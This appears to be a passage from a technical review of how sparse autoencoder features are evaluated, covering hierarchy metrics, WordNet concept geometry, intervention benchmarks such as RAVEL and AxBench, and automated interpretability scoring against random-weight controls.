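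The condition can't replace coverage, because it doesn't detect absorption. If the "labrador" latent fires on labradors in place of the "dog" latent, its decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71). The inner products are then 1 and 0.71, and the pair still scores 0.71 despite the absorption. Cao and colleagues keep both conditions for a different reason. A latent for word beginnings such as "Mon" and "Poly" was better aligned with the "Monday" concept than the time latent was, so alignment alone would have picked the wrong parent.

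In a real model d\* is unknown, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child is active from all other tokens. The estimate depends on what those other tokens are. If they were mostly dogs other than labradors, at (1, 0), the probe would learn (0, 1), the direction that distinguishes labradors from other dogs, and the true parent would score 0. The probe worked as intended in the two problem cases. The dense latent was poorly aligned with all ten children tested, and the time latent was much less aligned with the political child than with the other two.

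To compare whole SAEs, Cao and colleagues built a hierarchy metric from the two conditions:

1. Sample 100 parents from the more frequently active half of the latents.
2. Find candidate children for each parent, either from the links stored in the tree or by a version of activation coverage.
3. Train a probe for each child.
4. Count the pair as hierarchical if both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe.

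With 24,576 latents, a parent chosen at random would be among the top five about once in 5,000 attempts. Tree SAEs had a substantially larger share of successful pairs than TopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAEs. Within Tree SAEs, the stored links did slightly better than pairs found by coverage. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some stored links still fail.

This comparison favours the Tree SAE because its loss rewards what the metric measures. Suppose an activation consists only of the child's concept, with length 1. The Tree SAE's loss adds the error of the parent's reconstruction to the error of parent and child together. If the parent is unrelated and the child alone reconstructs the activation, the errors are 1 and 0. If the two latents are at right angles and contribute equally, the errors are 0.5 and 0. An ordinary SAE counts only the joint error, which is 0 in both cases, so its loss does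 not favour the related parent. Cao and colleagues rightly present a more general version of this argument as a strength of their design. But because of this overlap between loss and metric, a high score mostly confirms that training worked.

The metric's target also comes from the child latent, not from an outside taxonomy. If a latent responded to both Mondays and invoices, the probe's direction would have to cover both, and the pair could still pass. A result for ordinary TopK SAEs, which have no built-in tree, depends less on the design. Cao and colleagues ranked the 20 children with the highest coverage for each of 100 parents, and pairs with higher coverage tended to meet the reconstruction condition more often.

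### How well parents summarise their children

Luo and colleagues measured the coverage of their HSAE's links and the reverse, how often a child is active when its parent is. The table gives both measures and the mismatch between parents and children (lower is better) for the HSAE and for SAEs that were trained separately and then linked.

| | HSAE, Gemma 2-2B | Separate SAEs, Gemma 2-2B | HSAE, Qwen3-4B | Separate SAEs, Qwen3-4B |
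|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent active when child is (coverage) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Child active when parent is | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mismatch | 21.3 | 36.1 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

Luo and colleagues cite the results for Qwen3-4B as a sign that the method carries over to other models. The HSAE beats the separate SAEs there, but its parents are inactive on about two thirds of their children's activations. The links are still far from random. Each level has about 50 active latents per token, so even in the smallest level, with 2,048 latents, the average latent is active on only 2.4% of tokens. An unrelated parent would be active on about the same share of its child's activations. The links therefore reflect some association, but a child's activations usually don't fall within its parent's.

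A higher score isn't always better. Two copies of the same latent would be perfect on all three scores, with a coverage of 1, a child-given-parent score of 1 and no mismatch, but they wouldn't form a hierarchy. A real parent should be active in nearly all the cases where its child is active, and also in cases where the child is not.

Siblings in a hierarchy should also divide their parent's cases among themselves. In Tree SAEs, children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues read this as a sign that the children represent different things, but low overlap is normal for sparse codes. In their sparsest two-layer Tree SAE, only 6 of the 18,432 latents in the lower layer are active on a token, so most pairs of latents are rarely active together. Comparing siblings with unrelated latents that are active equally often would show whether 3% is low. Luo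 and colleagues found that siblings in the HSAE overlapped no more than in ordinary SAEs.

None of these scores involves meaning, so Luo and colleagues also had a language model judge 5,000 of the HSAE's links. For each latent, the judge was given the ten texts with the strongest activity and five sampled in proportion to activity. The judge wasn't told which latent was the supposed parent and didn't have to name one, so a link that pointed the wrong way could count as correct.

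### Splitting, absorption and the first-letter test

Testing whether a general (parent) latent stays active on its children's cases requires labels from outside the SAE. The parent can fail this test because splitting has replaced it with narrower latents, or because absorption has left it inactive on some of the cases it should cover.

The standard test uses the first letters of words, since the correct answer is known for every word. Researchers train a probe to find the direction for a label such as "starts with S", and identify the main latent, the one that best predicts that label. They then check whether other latents supply part of the direction. Muchane and colleagues report the share that these other latents supply. If the latents active on "short" contribute 10 units in total along the direction and the main latent contributes 7 of them, the share is 0.3.

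Muchane and colleagues found less absorption in their H-SAE, which attaches a small SAE to each top-level latent, than in a standard SAE. Absorption also grew more slowly as they widened the dictionary. Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their HSAE, which did clearly better on absorption than the separate SAE with 16,384 latents but not with 2,048, where the HSAE scored 0.98 and the separate SAE 0.99. These results are good evidence that a structured prior protects general latents from absorption in large dictionaries.

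The first-letter absorption test is weaker evidence about hierarchies of meaning, because "short" is a special case of "starts with S" only in spelling and the test has just one level above the word. The test also doesn't examine links between general and specific features, since a Matryoshka SAE has little absorption even though it stores no such links.

The H-SAE is more consistent across translations than the baseline. For English and French, 3.8 of the eight strongest latents are shared, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. The comparison ignores sublatents, so it doesn't test the relation between parents and children.

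Muchane and colleagues rely on examples as evidence of hierarchy. A latent for question words has sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who", which is a clear hierarchy. A latent for airports has sublatents for American airports, the token "airport" and airport size. Another has "Stanford" under "Bay Area", although Stanford is a part of the Bay Area rather than a kind of it. They published hundreds of these visualisations, but chose examples with strongly active sublatents for clarity. Counting how many links in a random sample are special cases, parts or related topics would give a better estimate of how common hierarchies are.

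### The geometry of WordNet concepts

A hierarchy could also show up in the language model's own vectors, without an SAE. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for one using WordNet. They studied unembedding vectors, of which a model has one for each token in its vocabulary. The model predicts the next token from the inner products of these vectors with its final activation. Adding a vector v to that activation changes the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens by

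v · (g₁ − g₀)

where g₁ and g₀ are the tokens' unembedding vectors.

Park and colleagues argue that a vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. All animal words must then have the same inner product with it. From this requirement they prove that the step from a parent to its child is at right angles to the parent:

v_parent · (v_child − v_parent) = 0

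The dog example has this geometry. The step from "dog", (1, 0), to "labrador", (1, 1), is (0, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 0).

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers each. They first "whitened" the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. They then estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. As predicted, these held-out words had values near 1, and random words had values near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to near 0. This is strong evidence that many WordNet categories have their own direction. Results for a Llama 3 model were similar.

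The vectors also had roughly the predicted effects. Adding the step from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-ratio of animal words to plant words by 5.1 on average and changed the log-ratio of reptiles to mammals by only −0.06. The reptile–mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.2, however, so the ratios for individual word pairs often shifted.

### Do meaningless categories pass too?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry. They expected words for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but found them roughly at right angles. Groups of about 100 random words each were also roughly at right angles. The shorter post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* lists one such group, beginning with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Random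 vectors from an untrained model gave similar pictures.

Their explanation uses a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are all at right angles. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and a alone a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, each with length 1, then

v_blegg · v_blegg = 1/3 and v_blegg · v_lant = 1/3

so v_blegg · (v_lant − v_blegg) is exactly 0, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but their argument works with averages.) Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so its vectors can't all be at right angles. But the cosine similarity of two random directions in 2,048 dimensions is typically only about 0.02, so nonsense categories come close to passing.

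The conference version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that partly answer this criticism. They calculated the cosine similarity between the parent and the step to its child under several conditions:

| Unembedding vectors | Parent | All words used | Separate 70% samples for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WordNet parent | near 0 | near 0 |
| Shuffled among words | WordNet parent | near 0 | about −0.2 |
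| Original | random category | far from 0 | far from 0 |

When the test uses all words, shuffled vectors pass too, so the original result is not evidence of a hierarchy. As with the bleggs, the parent's words only need to include the child's for the vectors to pass.

The random parents are also a weaker control than they may seem. If parent and child share no words and all word vectors are at right angles to each other, v_parent · v_child is 0. The expression then reduces to −‖v_parent‖², which gives a cosine of −0.71 when v_parent and v_child are equally long. Meaningless vectors would therefore also give a cosine far from 0.

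The test with separate samples is the informative one because the parent's words no longer include the child's. For averages of vectors at right angles to one another, with twice as many words in the parent as in the child, the expected cosine is about −0.24, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention for shuffled vectors. The cosine for the original vectors stays near 0, which suggests that words in a category share a component that shows up in any large sample of them. The nonsense categories of Golechha and colleagues weaken the evidence from the pictures of right angles, but they don't undermine this result.

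It still doesn't follow that the model has a mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. They found that this association between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet:

association = 1.97 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

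A word one step away therefore has an association of 0.57, and a word two steps away 0.17. Nava and Wyart built vectors whose inner products equal these values, so the only inputs were WordNet distances and a curve fitted to word counts. The vector from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, and shuffling the parents gave clearly different results.

Their theory also predicts that the main directions of variation should separate broad branches before narrow ones, such as plants from animals first, and then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Park and colleagues didn't test this. Nava and Wyart checked it on many small trees of 15 words, using both simple word vectors and Gemma's unembeddings. Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. The vectors therefore contain the hierarchy, but ordinary word statistics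 may be enough to produce it.

None of this transfers directly to SAEs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their whitening method works only for the final layer, whereas researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.

### Controls for the links

A shuffled tree is the most direct control for an SAE's parent-child links. The researcher randomly reassigns the children, keeping the number under each parent the same, and recalculates the scores. If the SAE has no gate, the researcher can shuffle the tree after training. This would be unfair for a gated tree, because the gate guarantees coverage only for the original links. A fair test would compare the gated SAE with a second one trained on a random tree, using a property that the gate doesn't guarantee, such as shared meaning.

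Luo and colleagues trained a version of the HSAE whose links they fixed early on instead of updating throughout. Its mismatch was 24.2, compared with 21.3 for the normal HSAE and 36.1 for separate SAEs. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on later updates, which suggests that the latents adapted to the links they were given. However, the early links already connected similar latents. Training with a random tree would show how much of the improvement comes from adaptation alone.

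Each parent should also be compared with random latents that are active about as often, because the coverage expected by chance depends on how often the parent is active. A parent active on 90% of tokens would have a coverage of about 0.9 with an unrelated child, while a coverage of 0.5 is fifty times the chance level for a parent active on 1% of tokens. This control doesn't replace a test of meaning. The dense latent of Cao and colleagues would pass it, because its coverage of 1 is far above the 0.2 expected by chance.

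For meaning, a researcher could use a taxonomy that played no part in training. WordNet would work as follows:

1. Match latents to WordNet categories using half of the words in each category, and confirm the matches on the other half.
2. For each link between matched latents, check whether the parent's category is above the child's in WordNet. A reversed link counts as an error.
3. Choose any thresholds on one branch, such as animals, and report results only for others, such as tools.
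4. Repeat the count with shuffled links, and with pairs that share a topic but not a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "leash".

Comparing against topical pairs matters because related words occur together whether or not one is a kind of the other. The scores reported for the H-SAE, the Tree SAE and the HSAE don't include this comparison, so they don't show how many of the links are hierarchical in WordNet's sense.

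## Testing whether the model uses a feature

A latent can match a category, and even fit into a hierarchy, without affecting the model's output. Suppose each activation has two numbers, both of which rise when a text is about France, but later layers use only the first. A latent with the decoder direction (0, 1) would be active on texts about France, yet removing it would not change the output. Researchers can tell whether the model uses a latent only by intervening, which means changing the latent while the model runs and observing what happens to the predictions.

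### Switching off, setting and swapping

If a latent has strength z and decoder direction d, changing its strength to α turns the activation x into

x′ = x + (α − z)d

and the model continues from x′ as usual. The common interventions differ in the choice of α:

- Ablation sets α to 0, which switches the latent off.
- Steering sets α to a value that the researcher chooses, usually a high one. A variant adds a fixed multiple of d, whatever z was.
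- Value swapping takes α from the model's run on a different input.

In the earlier dog example, a labrador has the activation (1, 1) and the "labrador" latent has the direction (0, 1). Ablating the latent gives (1, 0), an ordinary dog. Steering the latent to 5 gives (1, 5), which no dog in the example has. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, prefer swapping in a value from another input, because most values a researcher could choose never occur on any input. Swapping only partly solves this problem, because the swapped value may never occur together with the values of the other latents on the input that receives it.

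### What to measure

An intervention test needs to measure the intended change, any unintended changes, and the damage from the SAE's reconstruction error alone. The formula above avoids this damage because it keeps the part of x that the SAE can't reconstruct. Some tests instead replace x with the edited reconstruction, which lacks that part. For a fair comparison, the baseline for these tests should be the model running on the unedited reconstruction rather than the untouched model.

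*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss recovered" to measure how much worse the model predicts when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The score compares the model's loss in that case with its normal loss and with its loss when the whole activation is set to zero. If these are 2.3, 2.0 and 12, for example, the score is (12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 0.97. It is this close to 1 only because zeroing the whole activation raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.3, which means that the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability than before.

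Makelov and colleagues used more specific measures for their task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". They recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, which is about 3.3 on average. One score, sufficiency, is the share of this difference that remains when the model runs on the reconstruction. For the other, necessity, they removed the reconstruction by replacing the activation with its average plus the SAE's error, and compared the result with using the average alone. Suppose the difference is 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the error added. The error then restores 0.6 of the 3.0 that was lost, so the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. A low score would mean that much of the information needed for the task lies outside the SAE's latents.

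### Paris, Tokyo and RAVEL

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave its other facts alone. The cities in the dataset have six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. To test a supposed continent feature, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the last token of the city's name.
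2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and swap in the value from Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts on which the answer changes to the other city's value, as in step 2. The isolation score is the share on which the other attributes' answers stay correct, as in step 3. The overall score is the average of the two.

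Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2-7B. Their SAE had 16,384 latents, and they used a classifier to choose the latents for each attribute. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), learns a small set of directions from examples of what the model should output after each edit.

| Method | Score on unseen entities | Score on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
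| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Supervised linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would have a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 100, if the model answers the unedited prompts correctly. Its overall score, the average of the two, would be 50, slightly more than the SAE's. Researchers should therefore report the two scores separately. The SAE's result also includes damage from its reconstruction error, because the edit replaced the whole activation with a reconstruction. In *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, exactly half of the prompts are about the edited attribute, so an edit with no effect would also be right about half the time.

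SAEBench runs RAVEL on Gemma 2-2B and uses 7,000 example edits to learn which latents to swap. Karvonen and colleagues left out the SAE's error here because keeping it often lowered the score by about 0.02, likely because the error still contains information about Paris, which works against the swap. A supervised method scored 0.87 out of 1. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a widely used SAE with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.71, with a cause score of 0.68. That is a real effect, but Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with parts frozen at random values did about as well as trained ones. Among the seven SAE designs in SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual sparsity levels.

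Poor isolation can come from the model rather than the SAE. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, as were latitude and longitude. If a model derives a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should change its language too, and an SAE that described this model correctly would score lower on isolation as a result.

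### Removing a concept from a classifier

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced two tests that use ablation, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They consider ablation a stricter test than steering, because strengthening a few important latents can be enough to change the output, whereas removing a concept requires finding all the latents that carry it.

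SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researchers train a linear probe to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that the probe can rely on gender. They then look for the latents that carry gender, using a second probe trained to predict it. Each latent gets the score

(d · p) × (mean strength on one gender − mean strength on the other)

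where p is the second probe's direction. A latent with d · p = 0.5 and mean strengths of 2.0 and 0.2 scores 0.9, while one that is equally active on both genders scores 0. The researchers switch off the highest-scoring latents and test the biased probe on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, and a probe trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the SCR score is (80 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.5.

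TPP doesn't require such a bias. Suppose separate probes for nurses, surgeons and dentists are each 95% accurate. Switching off the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy to 70% and that of the other two to 93%. The intended drop is 25 points and the unintended drop is 2, so these latents contribute 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 to the score.

Both tests measure how the ablation affects a probe that the researchers trained, without running the rest of the language model, so they don't examine the model's own behaviour. Good scores would show that a few latents contain most of the information about gender that a linear classifier can extract, but the model might never use them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also concludes that SCR and TPP fail as measures of SAE quality.

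The gender task may also be too easy. Samuel Marks, whose earlier method SHIFT is the basis for SCR, notes that deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too. He still sees promise in the approach because, unlike most other methods, it can remove a known bias without labelled data that separate gender from profession.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2-2B and 9B. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 example texts.

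For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it at 14 strengths. They used half the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to test it. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a single 0 makes it 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

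The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the AUC for telling texts with the concept from texts without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: fine-tune a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean: mean activation with the concept minus mean without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
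| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

DiffMean, which takes only two averages and a subtraction, beat the SAE at both detection and steering. The table also gives direct evidence that tracking a concept is different from affecting it. Choosing latents with labelled texts made them much better at detection but no better at steering, and linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE.

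For example, let s be the strength of a concept and n some unrelated variation, and suppose that the activation is (s + n, n). The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because (s + n) − n = s. But the concept moves the activation along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) would also change the second number, which doesn't depend on the concept. For the same reason, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE's decoder directions, rather than the encoder weights that detect them, as its features.

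Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions account for part of the SAEs' low score, because they steer with the wrong latent when a description is wrong. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction training.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They discarded latents with little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They then steered Gemma 2-9B with these latents, choosing the strength separately for each one. On the AxBench ratings, steering scored below prompting but came close to LoRA on several forums.

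The result shows that well-chosen latents can steer much better than AxBench suggested. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also did better with the tags, possibly because they are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. It is also not entirely clear why the SAEs improved. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, whereas Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, the labels and the selection of latents probably mattered more than the strengths. A hundred latents picked at random, with their original descriptions, scored about as badly as SAEs did in AxBench.

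SAEs rarely show a clear advantage over simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which, with little labelled data, ablating SAE latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. They caution that each such success is a single example. Makelov and colleagues found that some SAEs trained on sentences from the task could edit names and positions about as effectively as a supervised dictionary. Both tasks involve simple, sharply defined concepts.

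### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, partly because of an experiment on detecting harmful intent in user requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect this intent even when the request included a jailbreak, a text meant to get around the model's safety training. They had 4,046 training examples and another 3,850 from different datasets, which included jailbreaks absent from training. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalize better to the second set than a probe on the full activation, since it should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

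An ordinary linear probe generalized better than probes on SAE latents. At layer 20 of Gemma 2-9B, the linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on new data. Single latents didn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did, but they performed noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction lost about 0.05 in AUC on the new data, compared with 0.002 on familiar data, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

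The SAEs were useful for finding faults in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and it could separate them because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the ordinary probe.

These experiments involve no interventions, so they test whether latents are useful detectors, not whether the model uses them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful intent" may not be one of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would lack a latent for it. Marks argues that sparse probes might not generalise better even with a perfect SAE. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He would find it fairer to let people use their understanding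 of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. The DeepMind team replied that their decision was based on several failed applications and known faults such as absorption, not on this experiment alone.

### When an edit works, and when it fails

As with the earlier "blue square" latent, a successful edit shows that a direction has an effect, but it doesn't show that the direction is the model's own unit. Any vector that overlaps with a direction the model uses will have some effect. For example, if later layers depend only on the first of two numbers, adding 10 × (0.6, 0.8) has the same effect on the output as adding 6 × (1, 0). Successful steering does confirm that a label describes a latent's effect. But the "blue square" latent would also pass this test, so passing is not enough to confirm a "ground truth" label, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest it would be.

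In AxBench, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well with every method. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model. An effect that appears only at strengths far above those seen on natural text is therefore weak evidence about what the latent normally does.

A failed edit is hard to interpret too, because there are several ways to miss a feature that the model does use:

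- **Redundancy.** Suppose that a later neuron is active if either of two latents is active. Switching off one of them changes nothing, and switching off both does. GPT-2 small has "backup" components that take over when the ones that normally supply the name are missing. Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of components at once to get a stronger effect.
- **Intervention size.** In the earlier layers that Wu and colleagues tested, the concept became more noticeable as they increased the strength, and then less so. A test at one strength could miss the effect on either side of the peak.
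- **Layer and position.** In Llama 2-7B, Huang and colleagues could change a city's country from about layer 8, but isolation rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16. In late layers, the model has already moved information about a word to the last token of the text, so an ablation at the word itself comes too late.
- **Absorption.** An absorbed "dog" latent is already at zero on labradors, so switching it off there does nothing.

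Before reporting that a latent has no effect, a researcher should test interventions at several strengths and layers, and also remove the latent together with others that carry the same concept.

### Controls

Three comparisons help to separate a latent's own effect from what any edit would do.

**Random directions of equal norm.** The researcher replaces (α − z)d with a random vector of the same length. If this changes the output just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the latent's direction. This control is easy to pass because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so the random edit barely changes the activation along the direction that matters. A harder version draws random vectors that vary in the same directions as real activations.

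**Other latents with the same firing rate** are also directions that the SAE learned, and they should be similar in strength. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their chosen latents with randomly selected ones, using the original descriptions for both, and the chosen ones steered better. But they didn't match the two groups by firing rate. Their procedure favours latents that are active on many tokens of a post, and such latents may be better at steering regardless of what they stand for.

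DiffMean is the simplest supervised direction for the same concept. It helps locate a failure, as a supervised probe does in detection tests, but it can also fail if its strength is wrong.

Suppose that swapping a latent changes the model's answer about a city's continent on 60% of prompts, without affecting its answer about the city's language. Swapping random vectors changes the continent on 1% of prompts, swapping other latents with the same firing rate changes it on 4%, and swapping a supervised direction changes it on 85%. The effect is then specific to the latent, though the latent captures less of the continent information than the supervised direction does. If the other latents changed the continent on 50% of prompts, most of the effect would have little to do with continents.

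## Scoring feature descriptions and comparing with random controls

The tests so far start with a concept the researcher has in mind. Most of an SAE's latents don't match any of these concepts, and a large SAE has too many latents for people to read through. Researchers therefore ask one language model to describe each latent and another to score the description, a procedure called automated interpretability. The average score has become a standard measure of an SAE's quality. But SAEs trained on a language model with random weights can also get high scores, so a score means little without a suitable control.

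### From texts to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this, which works as follows:

1. Run the language model and the SAE over a large sample of text, 10 million tokens in their case, and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model (the explainer) some texts on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description. Paulo and colleagues used 40 texts of 32 tokens each.
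3. Give the description to a second language model (the scorer), along with new texts, and ask which of them activate the latent.
4. Compare the answers with the latent's real activity.

SAEBench uses a similar procedure. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives its score as simple accuracy:

score = (correct predictions) / (test texts)

If the scorer recognises 40 of 50 active texts and rejects 48 of 50 inactive ones, the score is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5.

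This version of the test, in which the scorer judges whole texts, is called detection. In fuzzing, some tokens in each test text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks fit the description. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the scorer predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Paulo and colleagues compared all three methods with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Each is therefore a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a human reader.

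The methods can disagree about a single latent. One description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. The scorer could recognise which tokens activated the latent but not which texts did. A meaningful latent can also score low. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

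### How the choice of texts raises the score

Suppose the strongest 20% of a latent's texts are about protective buffers, while the rest mention film buffs or the television character Buffy. An explainer given only the strongest texts will produce the description "buffers". If the 50 active test texts also come from the strongest 20%, and the 50 inactive ones are unrelated, the scorer classifies all 100 correctly and the score is 1. If the active test texts come from the latent's whole range, only 10 of them fit the description, and the score falls to (10 + 50) / 100 = 0.6.

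The example is modelled on a real latent in an SAE for Gemma 2-9B. Paulo and colleagues tested two descriptions of it on texts from the whole range of activation strengths. The description written from the texts that activated the latent most strongly had a detection score of 0.74, and a broader one that included "buffs" and Buffy had 0.93. The opposite happened with a latent for food. Its description scored 0.89 when the explainer read the strongest texts and 0.54 when it read a random selection, in which the pattern was harder to see. No single way of choosing texts for the explainer is always best, but the test texts should always cover the whole range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores latents directly from the texts that activate them, without an explainer.

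The choice of inactive texts affects the score just as much. Suppose a latent is active only on "Monday" but its description says "days of the week". If the inactive texts are random and 2% of them name another day, the scorer is wrong about that 2%, and the score is 0.99. If all the inactive texts name another day, the scorer is wrong about all of them, and the score falls to 0.5. Most tests use random inactive texts, which are rarely close to the latent's topic because most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data.

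*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* made the test harder by using inactive texts on which a latent with a similar decoder direction was active. For randomly chosen latents, the average AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.71 in Gemma 2-2B and from 0.82 to 0.68 in Llama 3.1 8B. Minder and colleagues made the test harder for their crosscoders by choosing inactive texts similar in meaning to the active ones. Scores from papers that chose their inactive texts differently are therefore not comparable.

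The way software builds a test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents and their descriptions. In active texts, the software marks only the tokens where the latent is fairly strong. In inactive texts, it marks as many tokens as the average active text has with any activity at all. Inactive texts therefore average 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for active texts. For 500 latents from GPT-2 small, Chen found that a rule that only counts marks, given the number in inactive texts, had an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for language models given the descriptions.

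The scorers don't seem to have depended on this cue. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to 0.50, but the score from the one original scorer Chen retested changed by only 0.001. Chen therefore doesn't conclude that published comparisons between SAEs are wrong. But a score of 0.84 on such a test is not by itself evidence that the description is good. Shuffling the descriptions among the latents is a more direct check. In a simulation test without such cues, the correlation with real activity was 0.33 for the correct descriptions and 0.01 for shuffled ones.

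### Language models with random weights

Even a description that passes this check may describe something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

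- the trained model;
- the model as it was before its training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output) left in place;
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word looked different.

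They trained a TopK SAE with 32 active latents per token on each version, at several layers, and scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had nearly the same AUC across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

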